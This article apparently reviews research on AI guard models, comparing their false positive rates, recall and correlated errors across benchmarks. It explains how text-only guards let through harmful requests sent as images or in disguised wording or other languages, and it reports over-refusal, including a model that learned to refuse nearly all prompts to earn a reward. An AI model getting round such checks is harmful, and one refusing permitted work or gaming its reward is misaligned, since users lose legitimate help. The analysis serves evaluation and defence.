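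Raising recall wouldn't improve precision much. A classifier that caught every harmful prompt but kept the same false positive rate would have a precision of 11%. When harmful prompts are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

The average also doesn't show whose requests are refused most often. If 2% of the harmless prompts, or 19,900, concern non-Christian religions and Llama Guard's ratio of 2.35 applies, the false positive rate for these prompts is 9.4%. The product then wrongly refuses about 1,870 of them, instead of 796 at the average rate. A deployer who reads a random sample of 50 blocked prompts would expect to see only two of these refusals and could easily miss the pattern.

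If the errors were independent, someone who sent 20 ordinary harmless prompts would have a 56% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, compared with 86% for someone who sent 20 harmless prompts about Islam or Judaism.

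## What the classifiers miss, and how much of the refusing they do

Deployers accept some wrongful refusals because they expect a guard model to stop harmful requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many harmful requests the guard misses, and how many it blocks that the answering model would have refused anyway.

### Fourteen guard models on one test

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 43,393 harmful texts and 35,938 safe ones. The models caught between 16% and 84% of the harmful texts. The table shows recall for eight of the models on the whole test and on two of its four sources. These are HarmBench, a set of blunt requests for harmful help, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web.

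| Guard model | Recall, whole test | False positive rate | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 100% | 80% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 77% | 31% | 99% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 12% | 82% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 92% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 81% | 20% |
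| MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech detector | 16% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The false positive rates are calculated from the recall and precision in the paper's main results. The paper's confusion matrices, which split each model's verdicts into right and wrong ones, don't match those results for several models and would put Llama Guard 4's false positive rate at 27%. The main results are more trustworthy because their accuracy figures are consistent with their recall and precision.

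Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm. But models that catch more harmful texts also tend to flag more safe ones, so the ranking partly reflects how readily each model flags anything. A filter that flagged every text would have a recall of 100% and rank first. Its F1 on this test would be 71%, higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

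Threats were the hardest category. The models caught 43% of them on average, compared with 71% of violent texts and 78% of texts about suicide and self-harm. Qwen3Guard caught the most threats, at 73%, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 11%.

Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of "explicit" harm but 83% of "implicit" harm, so Harsh and colleagues suspect that it matches keywords. But the "implicit" group evidently includes profanity, which a keyword filter would catch easily, and Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard's taxonomy has no category for profanity, but this can't be the only one, because the model also missed more than two thirds of hate and of sexual content, which the taxonomy does cover.

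### Perspective as the judge

Google's Perspective API supplied the label for every safe text in this test and for 73% of the harmful ones. The test therefore mostly measures how well 14 classifiers agree with Perspective. If Perspective scored a harmless sentence as toxic because it mentioned gay people, a guard model that correctly let it through was counted as missing a harmful text. When other researchers rescored the same web texts with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by about half, so many of these labels depend on which version was used.

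Another problem is that Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the opening of each web text (the prompt) and its continuation. An opening that scores 0.2 and a continuation that scores 0.9 average 0.55, which is above their cut-off of 0.5, so the text counts as harmful. But they say they tested the guards only on prompts, so a guard that correctly passed the harmless opening would have been marked wrong.

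The human-labelled part of the test may have a similar flaw. It comes from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels each question and its answer together, as Hu points out in *Safety-Flag* (2026). A harmless question with a harmful answer would therefore count as harmful even if the guard read only the question.

This could explain some of gpt-oss-safeguard's poor result. It caught 36% of the harmful BeaverTails texts in this test, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that it scores an F1 of 84 when judging BeaverTails responses, which requires a recall of at least 72%. Gpt-oss-safeguard also follows whatever policy it receives, and Harsh and colleagues wrote the policies, so another deployer's wording might have produced a different figure.

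When Harsh and colleagues raised their cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, so that only the most toxic web texts counted as harmful, Llama Guard 4's recall doubled from 25% to 50%. Most of that rise came about because the other three sources now made up a larger share of the harmful texts, 61%. On the web texts alone, recall rose only from about 17% to 29%. Llama Guard 4 does miss most of the toxic web texts, but an insult copied from a web page is very different from a request to a chatbot.

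The test's other 257 harmful texts are blunt prompts from HarmBench and a similar set, StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench prompts and 93% of the StrongREJECT ones. Qwen3Guard, which ranked first overall, caught every HarmBench prompt but only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while WildGuard caught all of the latter. Harsh and colleagues attribute these differences to "dataset-specific biases", which doesn't explain much.

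### Strict on one test, lax on another

Hu compared four guard models on about 1,200 items from six datasets, half of them harmful, and used each dataset's own labels. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless items and missed 34.5% of the harmful ones. WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%, although its training data included material related to one of the datasets. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%, and Hu attributes many of its misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

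In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions, the smallest ShieldGemma model blocked more than 98% of harmful queries and only 1.3% of harmless ones. *TRACE* found that the same model blocked far too much, though a faulty set-up may explain that result. Someone who read only one of these papers would form a firm and probably wrong idea of how strict ShieldGemma is.

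Much of the disagreement comes from borderline prompts. Suppose a test contains 100 of them and a guard flags none. The guard has 100 misses if the annotators labeled the prompts harmful, but no errors if they labeled them safe. A stricter guard that flags all 100 has no errors under the first set of labels and 100 false positives under the second.

Annotators have good reason to differ on such prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that some dataset builders let borderline prompts pass because they trust the answering model to reply sensibly, while others want to stop any risky prompt before it reaches the model. The Qwen team found that datasets and guards disagreed more about prompts than about responses, which fits this explanation because judging a response doesn't require guessing how the model will reply.

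A deployer still has to choose a guard, and Hu gives a formula for comparing the costs:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate.

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. Hu applies it to general language models, but it also works for guards. If a miss is ten times as bad, WildGuard is the better choice when more than about 3.4% of requests are harmful, and Llama Guard 3 is better when fewer are. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 26%. Harmful requests probably make up well under 3.4% of what most ordinary products receive, so Llama Guard 3 could suit them better even though it misses three times as much harmful content as WildGuard.

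### Other languages and images

Some gaps in a classifier's coverage are so large that moving the threshold would hardly help. In the Qwen team's tests on a multilingual set of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 was 94 in English, 81 in Chinese and 17 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88 in Arabic in its strict mode. A deployer who tested WildGuard in English and then opened the product to Arabic speakers would have almost no working filter for them.

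Classifiers that accept only text miss even more when requests arrive as images. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests as text and then sent the same words as pictures. WildGuard blocked all 100 text versions and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures.

Both guards also blocked none of the harmless requests that the researchers sent as pictures, including 100 chosen because they look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the guards blind rather than inaccurate. The software never passed them the image, so they returned the same result every time. Both would also get a perfect score on a test of false positives on images.

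Replacing a text-only guard with one that also reads images closes this gap but adds wrongful refusals. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts both text and images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form. When harmless requests were presented as images, it also blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary ones and 81 of the 100 that look dangerous.

Guards that accept images can still miss harm that involves them. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested 15 guard set-ups that accept several kinds of input. Their average recall was 89% on HarmBench's written requests but only 39% on SIUO, a test in which the text and the image are each harmless but harmful in combination. OpenAI's current moderation model has a different gap, as it gives no hate score to a hateful message in a picture.

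### Who produced the refusal

Companies and researchers often report how many harmful requests a product refused without separating the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately. They identified the guard's blocks by its fixed message and used an AI model to identify the other refusals. The next table shows their results for WildGuard in front of two open models that read images, InternVL3 and Pixtral. Each test used 100 harmful requests, and the ranges cover both models and two ways of disguising a request.

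| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that contained none of the request, which was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A real product can face the first two situations. The third happens only in a laboratory, when the evaluator gives the guard the original request and the answering model the disguised one. An attacker wouldn't show the guard the original request. Zhang and colleagues found that several released testing programs contain fields that make this evaluation mistake easy, but they found no other published result inflated by it.

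The guard's share of the refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the guard checks first and is credited with every harmful request that both it and the model would have refused. To find out what the guard adds, the researchers also ran both answering models without one. This table shows how many of 100 undisguised harmful requests got a harmful answer.

| Guard | InternVL3, text | InternVL3, image | Pixtral, text | Pixtral, image |
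|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 45 | 60 |
| WildGuard | 0 | 7 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 61 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the 100 text requests, whether it was placed in front of Pixtral or InternVL3. It cut the number of harmful answers from Pixtral from 45 to 9, but didn't reduce the number from InternVL3, which already refused nearly all the requests that the guard blocked. Llama Guard 3 still produced 84% of the refusals in the InternVL3 product, so a company that counted only blocks would think the guard was very effective there.

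WildGuard stopped the five harmful answers that InternVL3 gave to text requests, so a guard can help even a fairly careful model. But five out of 100 is a small number to judge by, and these models are much weaker than today's best models.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examined harmful requests that an answering model had not refused. Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of the 105 requests in this test. Low recall is to be expected because this selection leaves the hard cases, but these are also the only harmful requests where a check on prompts can make a difference.

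Further training made the guard much better at catching the requests the model had answered, with three retrained versions catching between 90% and 99% of them. But these versions also wrongly flagged between 13% and 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before retraining.

### The price of a second check

When a guard correctly blocks a prompt, the model behind it would often have refused anyway. But most of the prompts the guard wrongly blocks would have gotten a sensible answer if they had reached the model.

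*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested 100 harmless prompts written to match harmful ones. The model refused 8% of them on its own, and the product refused 26% when a guard model checked the prompts first, so the guard caused at least 18 of the 26 refusals. The paper counts guard blocks and model refusals together because the difference "does not matter to the user", which is fair, but a deployer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which of the two caused each refusal.

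The number of wrongful blocks also depends heavily on the guard. Zhang and colleagues sent harmless text requests through the same two text-only guards. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary requests and 78 of 100 that looked dangerous, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 of the ordinary requests and 10 of the dangerous-looking ones. Even the ordinary requests came from a benchmark of excessive refusals, so the rates are probably lower in real products.

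We return to the example of a product that receives a million prompts, 5,000 of them harmful, with a guard that wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, we assume the answering model never refuses a harmless prompt.

| Harmful prompts the model refuses on its own | Share of the rest that the guard catches | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful answer prevented |
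|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, like Pixtral | 80% | 1,800 | 39,800 | 22 |
| 95%, like InternVL3 | 80% | 200 | 39,800 | 199 |
| 95%, like InternVL3 | 5% | about 13 | 39,800 | about 3,200 |

The last row is the most pessimistic because it applies Llama Guard 3's result on one small set of requests to everything the model fails to refuse. Whether 199 wrongful refusals are too many depends on what they prevent. Most people would accept them to prevent help with a biological weapon, but they are much harder to justify if they only prevent an insult that anyone can find online.

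A guard can also be useful when the model already tends to refuse harmful requests, because a deployer may want to block requests the model would otherwise answer, such as those for legal advice on a bank's website.

Checking only the response gives the deployer a better trade-off between missed harm and wrongful refusals. Every prompt reaches the answering model, and the guard can prevent harm only when the model has given a harmful answer. A harmless question that sounds dangerous gets through if the answer is plainly harmless. But the deployer pays for answers that the guard discards, and the guard can still misjudge a harmless answer.

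### When the guard trains the model

A guard's judgments can also affect refusals in a product that doesn't run a guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to supply the reward for training an answering model, Qwen3-4B. This method is called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

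In the first version, a response earned 1 if the guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, including when the label was "controversial". With the model's reasoning mode off, the share of responses that a larger Qwen model classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The model learned to refuse because a refusal almost always earns the full reward.

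The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%, even if it refused every harmful one.

The second version added a score *h* from another model that rates helpfulness:

- if the guard found the reasoning or answer unsafe, the reward was the lower of −10 and *h*;
- if the response was a refusal, the reward was the lower of −5 and *h*;
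- otherwise the reward was *h*.

A refusal was now better than a harmful answer but usually worse than a safe, useful one. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, below its starting level, and the larger Qwen model classified 86.5% of responses as safe. WildGuard, the team's second judge, classified 98.1% as safe. The low refusal rate suggests that the model often answered harmful prompts with a safe response, such as a warning or a harmless alternative, instead of refusing.

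If a company trains its model this way, a refusal that came from the guard's classification will look like an ordinary model refusal. Zhang and colleagues' method would attribute it to the model, and it would persist even if a deployer switched off the product's own guard.

The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts and didn't test whether the guard's particular mistakes carried over to the resulting model. An error such as misreading "bateram" might not carry over, because the training might not include any conversations about time clocks. A broader tendency, such as treating most questions about weapons as unsafe, seems much more likely to carry over, and every product built on that model would then have it.

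## Whether different guard models make the same mistakes

When a guard model blocks a harmless question, the user can switch to a product that runs a different one, and the deployer can replace the model after enough complaints. Neither change helps much if the new model blocks the same harmless questions.

### Two guards and 1,000 harmless requests

Suppose two guards check the same 1,000 harmless requests and each wrongly flags 50. If their errors were independent, they would share about 2.5 of them (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they shared 30 instead, their errors would not be independent.

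| | Guard B flags | Guard B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Guard A passes | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A user who switches to guard B after a refusal from guard A gets a second refusal in 30 of 50 cases (60%). If the two guards' errors were independent, the rate would be 5%.

Researchers often measure this overlap with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to errors coded as 1 and correct verdicts coded as 0. If *a* and *b* are the two false positive rates, then on harmless requests

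φ = (share that both flag − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

In the example, φ is (0.03 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or 0.58. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. When both guards have the same false positive rate *p*,

chance of a second refusal = *p* + φ(1 − *p*).

If *p* is small, φ is therefore roughly the chance that switching guard models leads to a second refusal. When *p* is 5% and φ is 0.2, that chance is 24%.

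The share of requests on which two guards agree is much less useful. The guards in the example agree on 96% of requests, but they would agree on 90.5% even if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is also 0.58 here. The paper's own version also uses the models' probabilities, so two guards that score a message 0.49 and 0.51 count as almost identical, even though they would reach different decisions with a threshold of 0.5.

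An error rate of 5% is realistic for some guards. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its new family of guards flagged an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts from real traffic.

### A family tree

Guard models from different developers might make the same mistakes because the developers started from the same language model, trained on the same examples, took labels from the same AI model or wrote similar taxonomies. The table shows shared starting models and shared training examples for 11 guards. Most of the table comes from a list in *TRACE*.

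| Guard model | Built on | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2 | Anthropic's public dataset, Meta's own data |
| Aegis Guard | Llama Guard | NVIDIA's Aegis dataset |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 or 3.2 | Anthropic's public dataset, Meta's own data |
| ThinkGuard | Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | Llama 3.1 | NVIDIA's own dataset |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Anthropic's public dataset, Google's own data |
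| WildGuard | Mistral | WildGuardMix |
| PolyGuard | Qwen 2.5 | PolyGuardMix |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen 3 | Alibaba's own data |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen 3 | Alibaba's own data, partly public |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | OpenAI's own data |

Five of the 11 guard models are based on Meta's Llama models and three on Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come from different companies and have different base models, but both companies drew on the same Anthropic dataset.

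Public training sets can spread errors further. Two guards described in 2026 are named after WildGuardMix, a dataset from 2024. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter-wildguardmix, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a successor. Any guard trained on this dataset, whatever its base model, can learn the mistakes that GPT-4 made when it checked the labels.

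A large model can also influence a guard without choosing its labels. For ThinkGuard, people had already labelled the BeaverTails examples, and GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then wrote explanations of why each label was right. The guard learned from both the labels and the explanations, so two guards trained on different human labels could still pick up the same way of reasoning about harm if one model wrote the explanations for both.

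Guards with similar taxonomies can produce the same refusals even if they have nothing else in common, because they apply similar rules. Changing the taxonomy can also make closely related guards err differently. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged far more legal prompts than the first Llama Guard, probably because Meta had added a category for specialised advice. Most benchmarks inherit such choices about categories too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) adapted the MLCommons taxonomy that Meta uses, but left out specialised advice because that category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context.

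### What guards inherit

NVIDIA made Aegis Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard with a method that trains only a small number of parameters, and a glitch in both models suggests that Aegis Guard inherited some of Llama Guard's behaviour. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) prints an output from each guard, for two unrelated conversations. Both guards give a verdict and then continue into the same irrelevant headline about the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. Wen and colleagues conclude that Aegis Guard's behaviour closely resembles Llama Guard's.

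Aegis Guard was built from Llama Guard, but their scores suggest that they reach different verdicts. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard had an F1 of 30, while the two versions of Aegis Guard had 66 and 63. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard scored 26 and the Aegis versions scored 54 and 53. The scoring also required the right harm category, which may account for part of the gap, but Aegis Guard would be unlikely to score twice as high if it gave the same verdicts as Llama Guard.

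Retraining can make a guard model classify very differently from the original. When Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails labels alone, its F1 rose from 64.5 to 83.7 on that dataset but fell slightly on OpenAI's, from 77.2 to 75.6. The retrained guard agreed more with the people who labelled BeaverTails, and any other guard trained on the same labels would probably shift the same way.

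*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models from six families for one learned weakness. The weakness was widespread, but it varied between models in ways that broadly matched their training data.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of shared examples. They fine-tuned eight language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on the same 900 or so sentences of financial news and compared the models' errors. Correlated errors were more widespread among the language models than among the image classifiers they tested. The researchers attribute this to the language models' similar architecture, but the experiment had no comparison group trained on different sentences, so the shared training sentences could be just as responsible.

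Guard models trained in the same way on the same data can still make different errors. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. For about 30% of the texts, at least one classifier reached a different verdict from the others, though any two classifiers probably disagreed on fewer. The classifiers were also much smaller than today's guard models. Still, if the seed decides this many borderline verdicts, two companies that train on the same data won't end up with the same false positives.

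Systems from the same company don't necessarily refuse similar things either. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked responses to material that the researchers thought should rarely be moderated. OpenAI's moderation API flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The API most often flagged topics that are sensitive in China, GPT-4.1 most often refused to discuss political figures, and GPT-5 had its highest refusal rate on abortion.

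Guard models from the same company can fail in different ways on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) sorts 15 guards into five groups, four defined by how the guards fail and one for guards that handle long inputs well. Two NVIDIA guards are in different failing groups.

### Commercial systems that fail together

The best evidence that separately built classifiers share errors comes from outside AI safety. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of commercial systems that recognised emotions in faces, recognised spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The audit covered three systems for each task, from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu, and 11 datasets in all. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their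 errors were independent.

Classifying reviews as positive or negative is the task most like a guard model's, because both involve reading a text and choosing between two labels. The table gives the results for the four sets of reviews, and its third column is the product of the three error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
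|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% |

When the most accurate system misjudged a review, both of the others also misjudged it about a third to three fifths of the time. In those cases, switching to either of them would not have helped.

Improving one system did little for the texts that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on the WAIMAI reviews, but at least one of the other two systems had already got each of those reviews right. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only about 10% of the gains came on cases where both other systems had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors available to fix. If guard models improve in the same way, a better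 version of one guard will mostly help people who could already have got an answer by switching to a product with a different guard.

Toups and colleagues deliberately don't adjust these figures for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person. But any classifier can misclassify a sarcastic review, and a review with the wrong label counts as a failure for every system that classifies it correctly. Some of the shared errors may therefore be errors in the dataset. Tests of guard models have the same problem, since their labels are often disputed.

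### Language models that share wrong answers

Guard models are language models, so studies of language models' errors are also relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM benchmark, the figures were 60% and 33%.

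On the larger set of models, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture added about 8, but most of the agreement was present even between models that shared neither. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A deployer who picks a competitor's guard model for variety may not know how much the two models have in common.

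But the 42% is not the chance that switching guards will fail. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. A guard has only two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about a prompt have made the same mistake. The relevant measure for guards is how often they are wrong about the same prompts, which Kim and colleagues' main measure does not include.

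*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation (φ) between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 depending on the two models. All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The difficulty of the sentence pairs, judged by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each one, explained little of this overlap.

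If two guards each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests and their errors have a φ of 0.39, the second guard would wrongly flag 42% of the harmless requests that the first one wrongly flags. The φ of 0.58 in the two-guard example would be near the top of Kohli's range. This comparison is rough, because his models were wrong about a third of the time on deliberately ambiguous material, and a decent guard wrongly flags a much smaller share of harmless requests.

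Choosing a guard from another family might lower the correlation somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to judge product data for online shops and found that the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the same formula, the chance of a second refusal would fall from about 55% to 37%. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges would. Model family clearly mattered on one dataset, but it did not simply explain the shared errors.

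Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This could make switching less useful as guards improve, but users would probably still be better off. If two guards each cut their false positive rate from 5% to 1%, while the chance that one refuses a harmless request the other has refused rose from 60% to 80%, the share of harmless requests that both refuse would fall from 3% to 0.8%.

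### What the error rates rule out

Several research teams have run different guards on the same harmless texts and published each guard's false positive rate. These rates show the maximum number of errors two guards could have shared. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests that look dangerous, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 10. The two guards shared at most 10 errors, so if a user had sent WildGuard's 78 blocked requests to Llama Guard 3, it would have blocked at most 10 of them, or 13%.

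The table applies the same reasoning to other tests. The legal prompts come from Kang and colleagues, and the web texts come from Harsh and colleagues. The last row comes from *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

| Harmless texts | Stricter guard | More lenient guard | Second refusal after switching to the lenient guard |
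|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that look dangerous | WildGuard, 78% | Llama Guard 3, 10% | At most 13% |
| Legal prompts | Llama Guard 2, 92% | WildGuard, 3% | At most 3% |
| Doubtful web texts | Qwen3Guard in strict mode, 46% | gpt-oss-safeguard, 7% | At most 15% |
| Prompts with three suspicious words | Granite Guardian, 10.6% | Qwen3Guard, 3.5% | At most 33% |

So not all guards make the same mistakes. A law firm whose assistant runs Llama Guard 2 could avoid nearly all these refusals by switching to WildGuard. Switching from WildGuard to Llama Guard 3 would help many people whose requests merely sound dangerous.

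Anywhere from none to all of the 10 requests that Llama Guard 3 blocked could have been among WildGuard's 78. If all of them were, someone who switched from Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard after a refusal would always have been refused again. When two guards' error rates on the same prompts add up to more than 100%, they must share some mistakes. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 73% of the legal prompts and Llama Guard 4 about 67%, so at least about 40% of the prompts must have triggered both. A lawyer refused by Llama Guard 4 would therefore also be refused by Llama Guard 3 at least about 60% of the time.

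Much of the benefit in the table comes from using a more lenient guard, which usually also lets through more harmful requests. Recall in Harsh and colleagues' test ranged from 16% to 84%. If deployers adjusted two guards until both wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, the rates would no longer limit how much the guards' errors could overlap, and the guards could share all of their errors or none.

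Indira Saravanan and Fraser directly compared the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma on five language models' answers to harmful questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of guards scored between 0.47 and 0.66, so the guards are well short of interchangeable. But kappa counts agreement on correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, so two guards can score highly because both are usually right. We can infer little from this about harmless questions like the one about the Brazilian time clock.

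### The missing test

No one seems to have published a count of the harmless prompts that more than one guard model wrongly blocks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that guards from different sources may fail together because they share training data and design choices, and calls for ways to measure this dependence.

The closest result comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested seven safeguards around one model on 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 prompts. If the refusals had been independent, 81 would have been expected, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts.

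However, only one of the seven was a guard model. The others included simple text filters and an extra instruction to the answering model. The answering model also refused 8 of the prompts with no safeguard, and the study counts those refusals in every safeguard's total. If those 8 prompts are set aside, independent errors on the other 92 would bring the expected total to about 68. More than half of the apparent overlap may therefore come from the answering model.

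A direct test would be simple to run:

1. Collect harmless prompts from ordinary traffic in several languages, and have several people label each one under a written policy.
2. Run every prompt through each guard, with the version, categories and threshold that products actually use, and save each score.
3. Count the false positives that each pair shares, and calculate φ and the chance of a second refusal in both directions.
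4. Repeat the count with thresholds that give every guard the same false positive rate, so that differences in strictness don't hide shared errors.
5. Compare pairs that share a base model, a training set or a taxonomy with pairs that share none of these.

The testers should report prompts that break one guard's rules separately from prompts that a guard misclassifies. Otherwise, two guards that both prohibit legal advice would seem to make the same mistake when they are applying the same rule, which a deployer could switch off.

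The test needs many prompts because false positives are rare, so XSTest is too small. If one model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 prompts and a second model also flags 60% of those 50, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts and the same flag rate, the margin would be about 4 points.

Some research teams may already have the verdicts needed to count the false positives that guards share. *TRACE* ran 18 guards on the same set of prompts, about 860 of them safe, and Harsh and colleagues ran 14 guards on 35,938 texts labelled safe. Goel and colleagues urge researchers to publish each model's prediction for every item alongside its overall score. If these teams did so, anyone could do the count in an afternoon, though someone would still have to read the texts that every guard flagged, because those are the most likely to be mislabelled.
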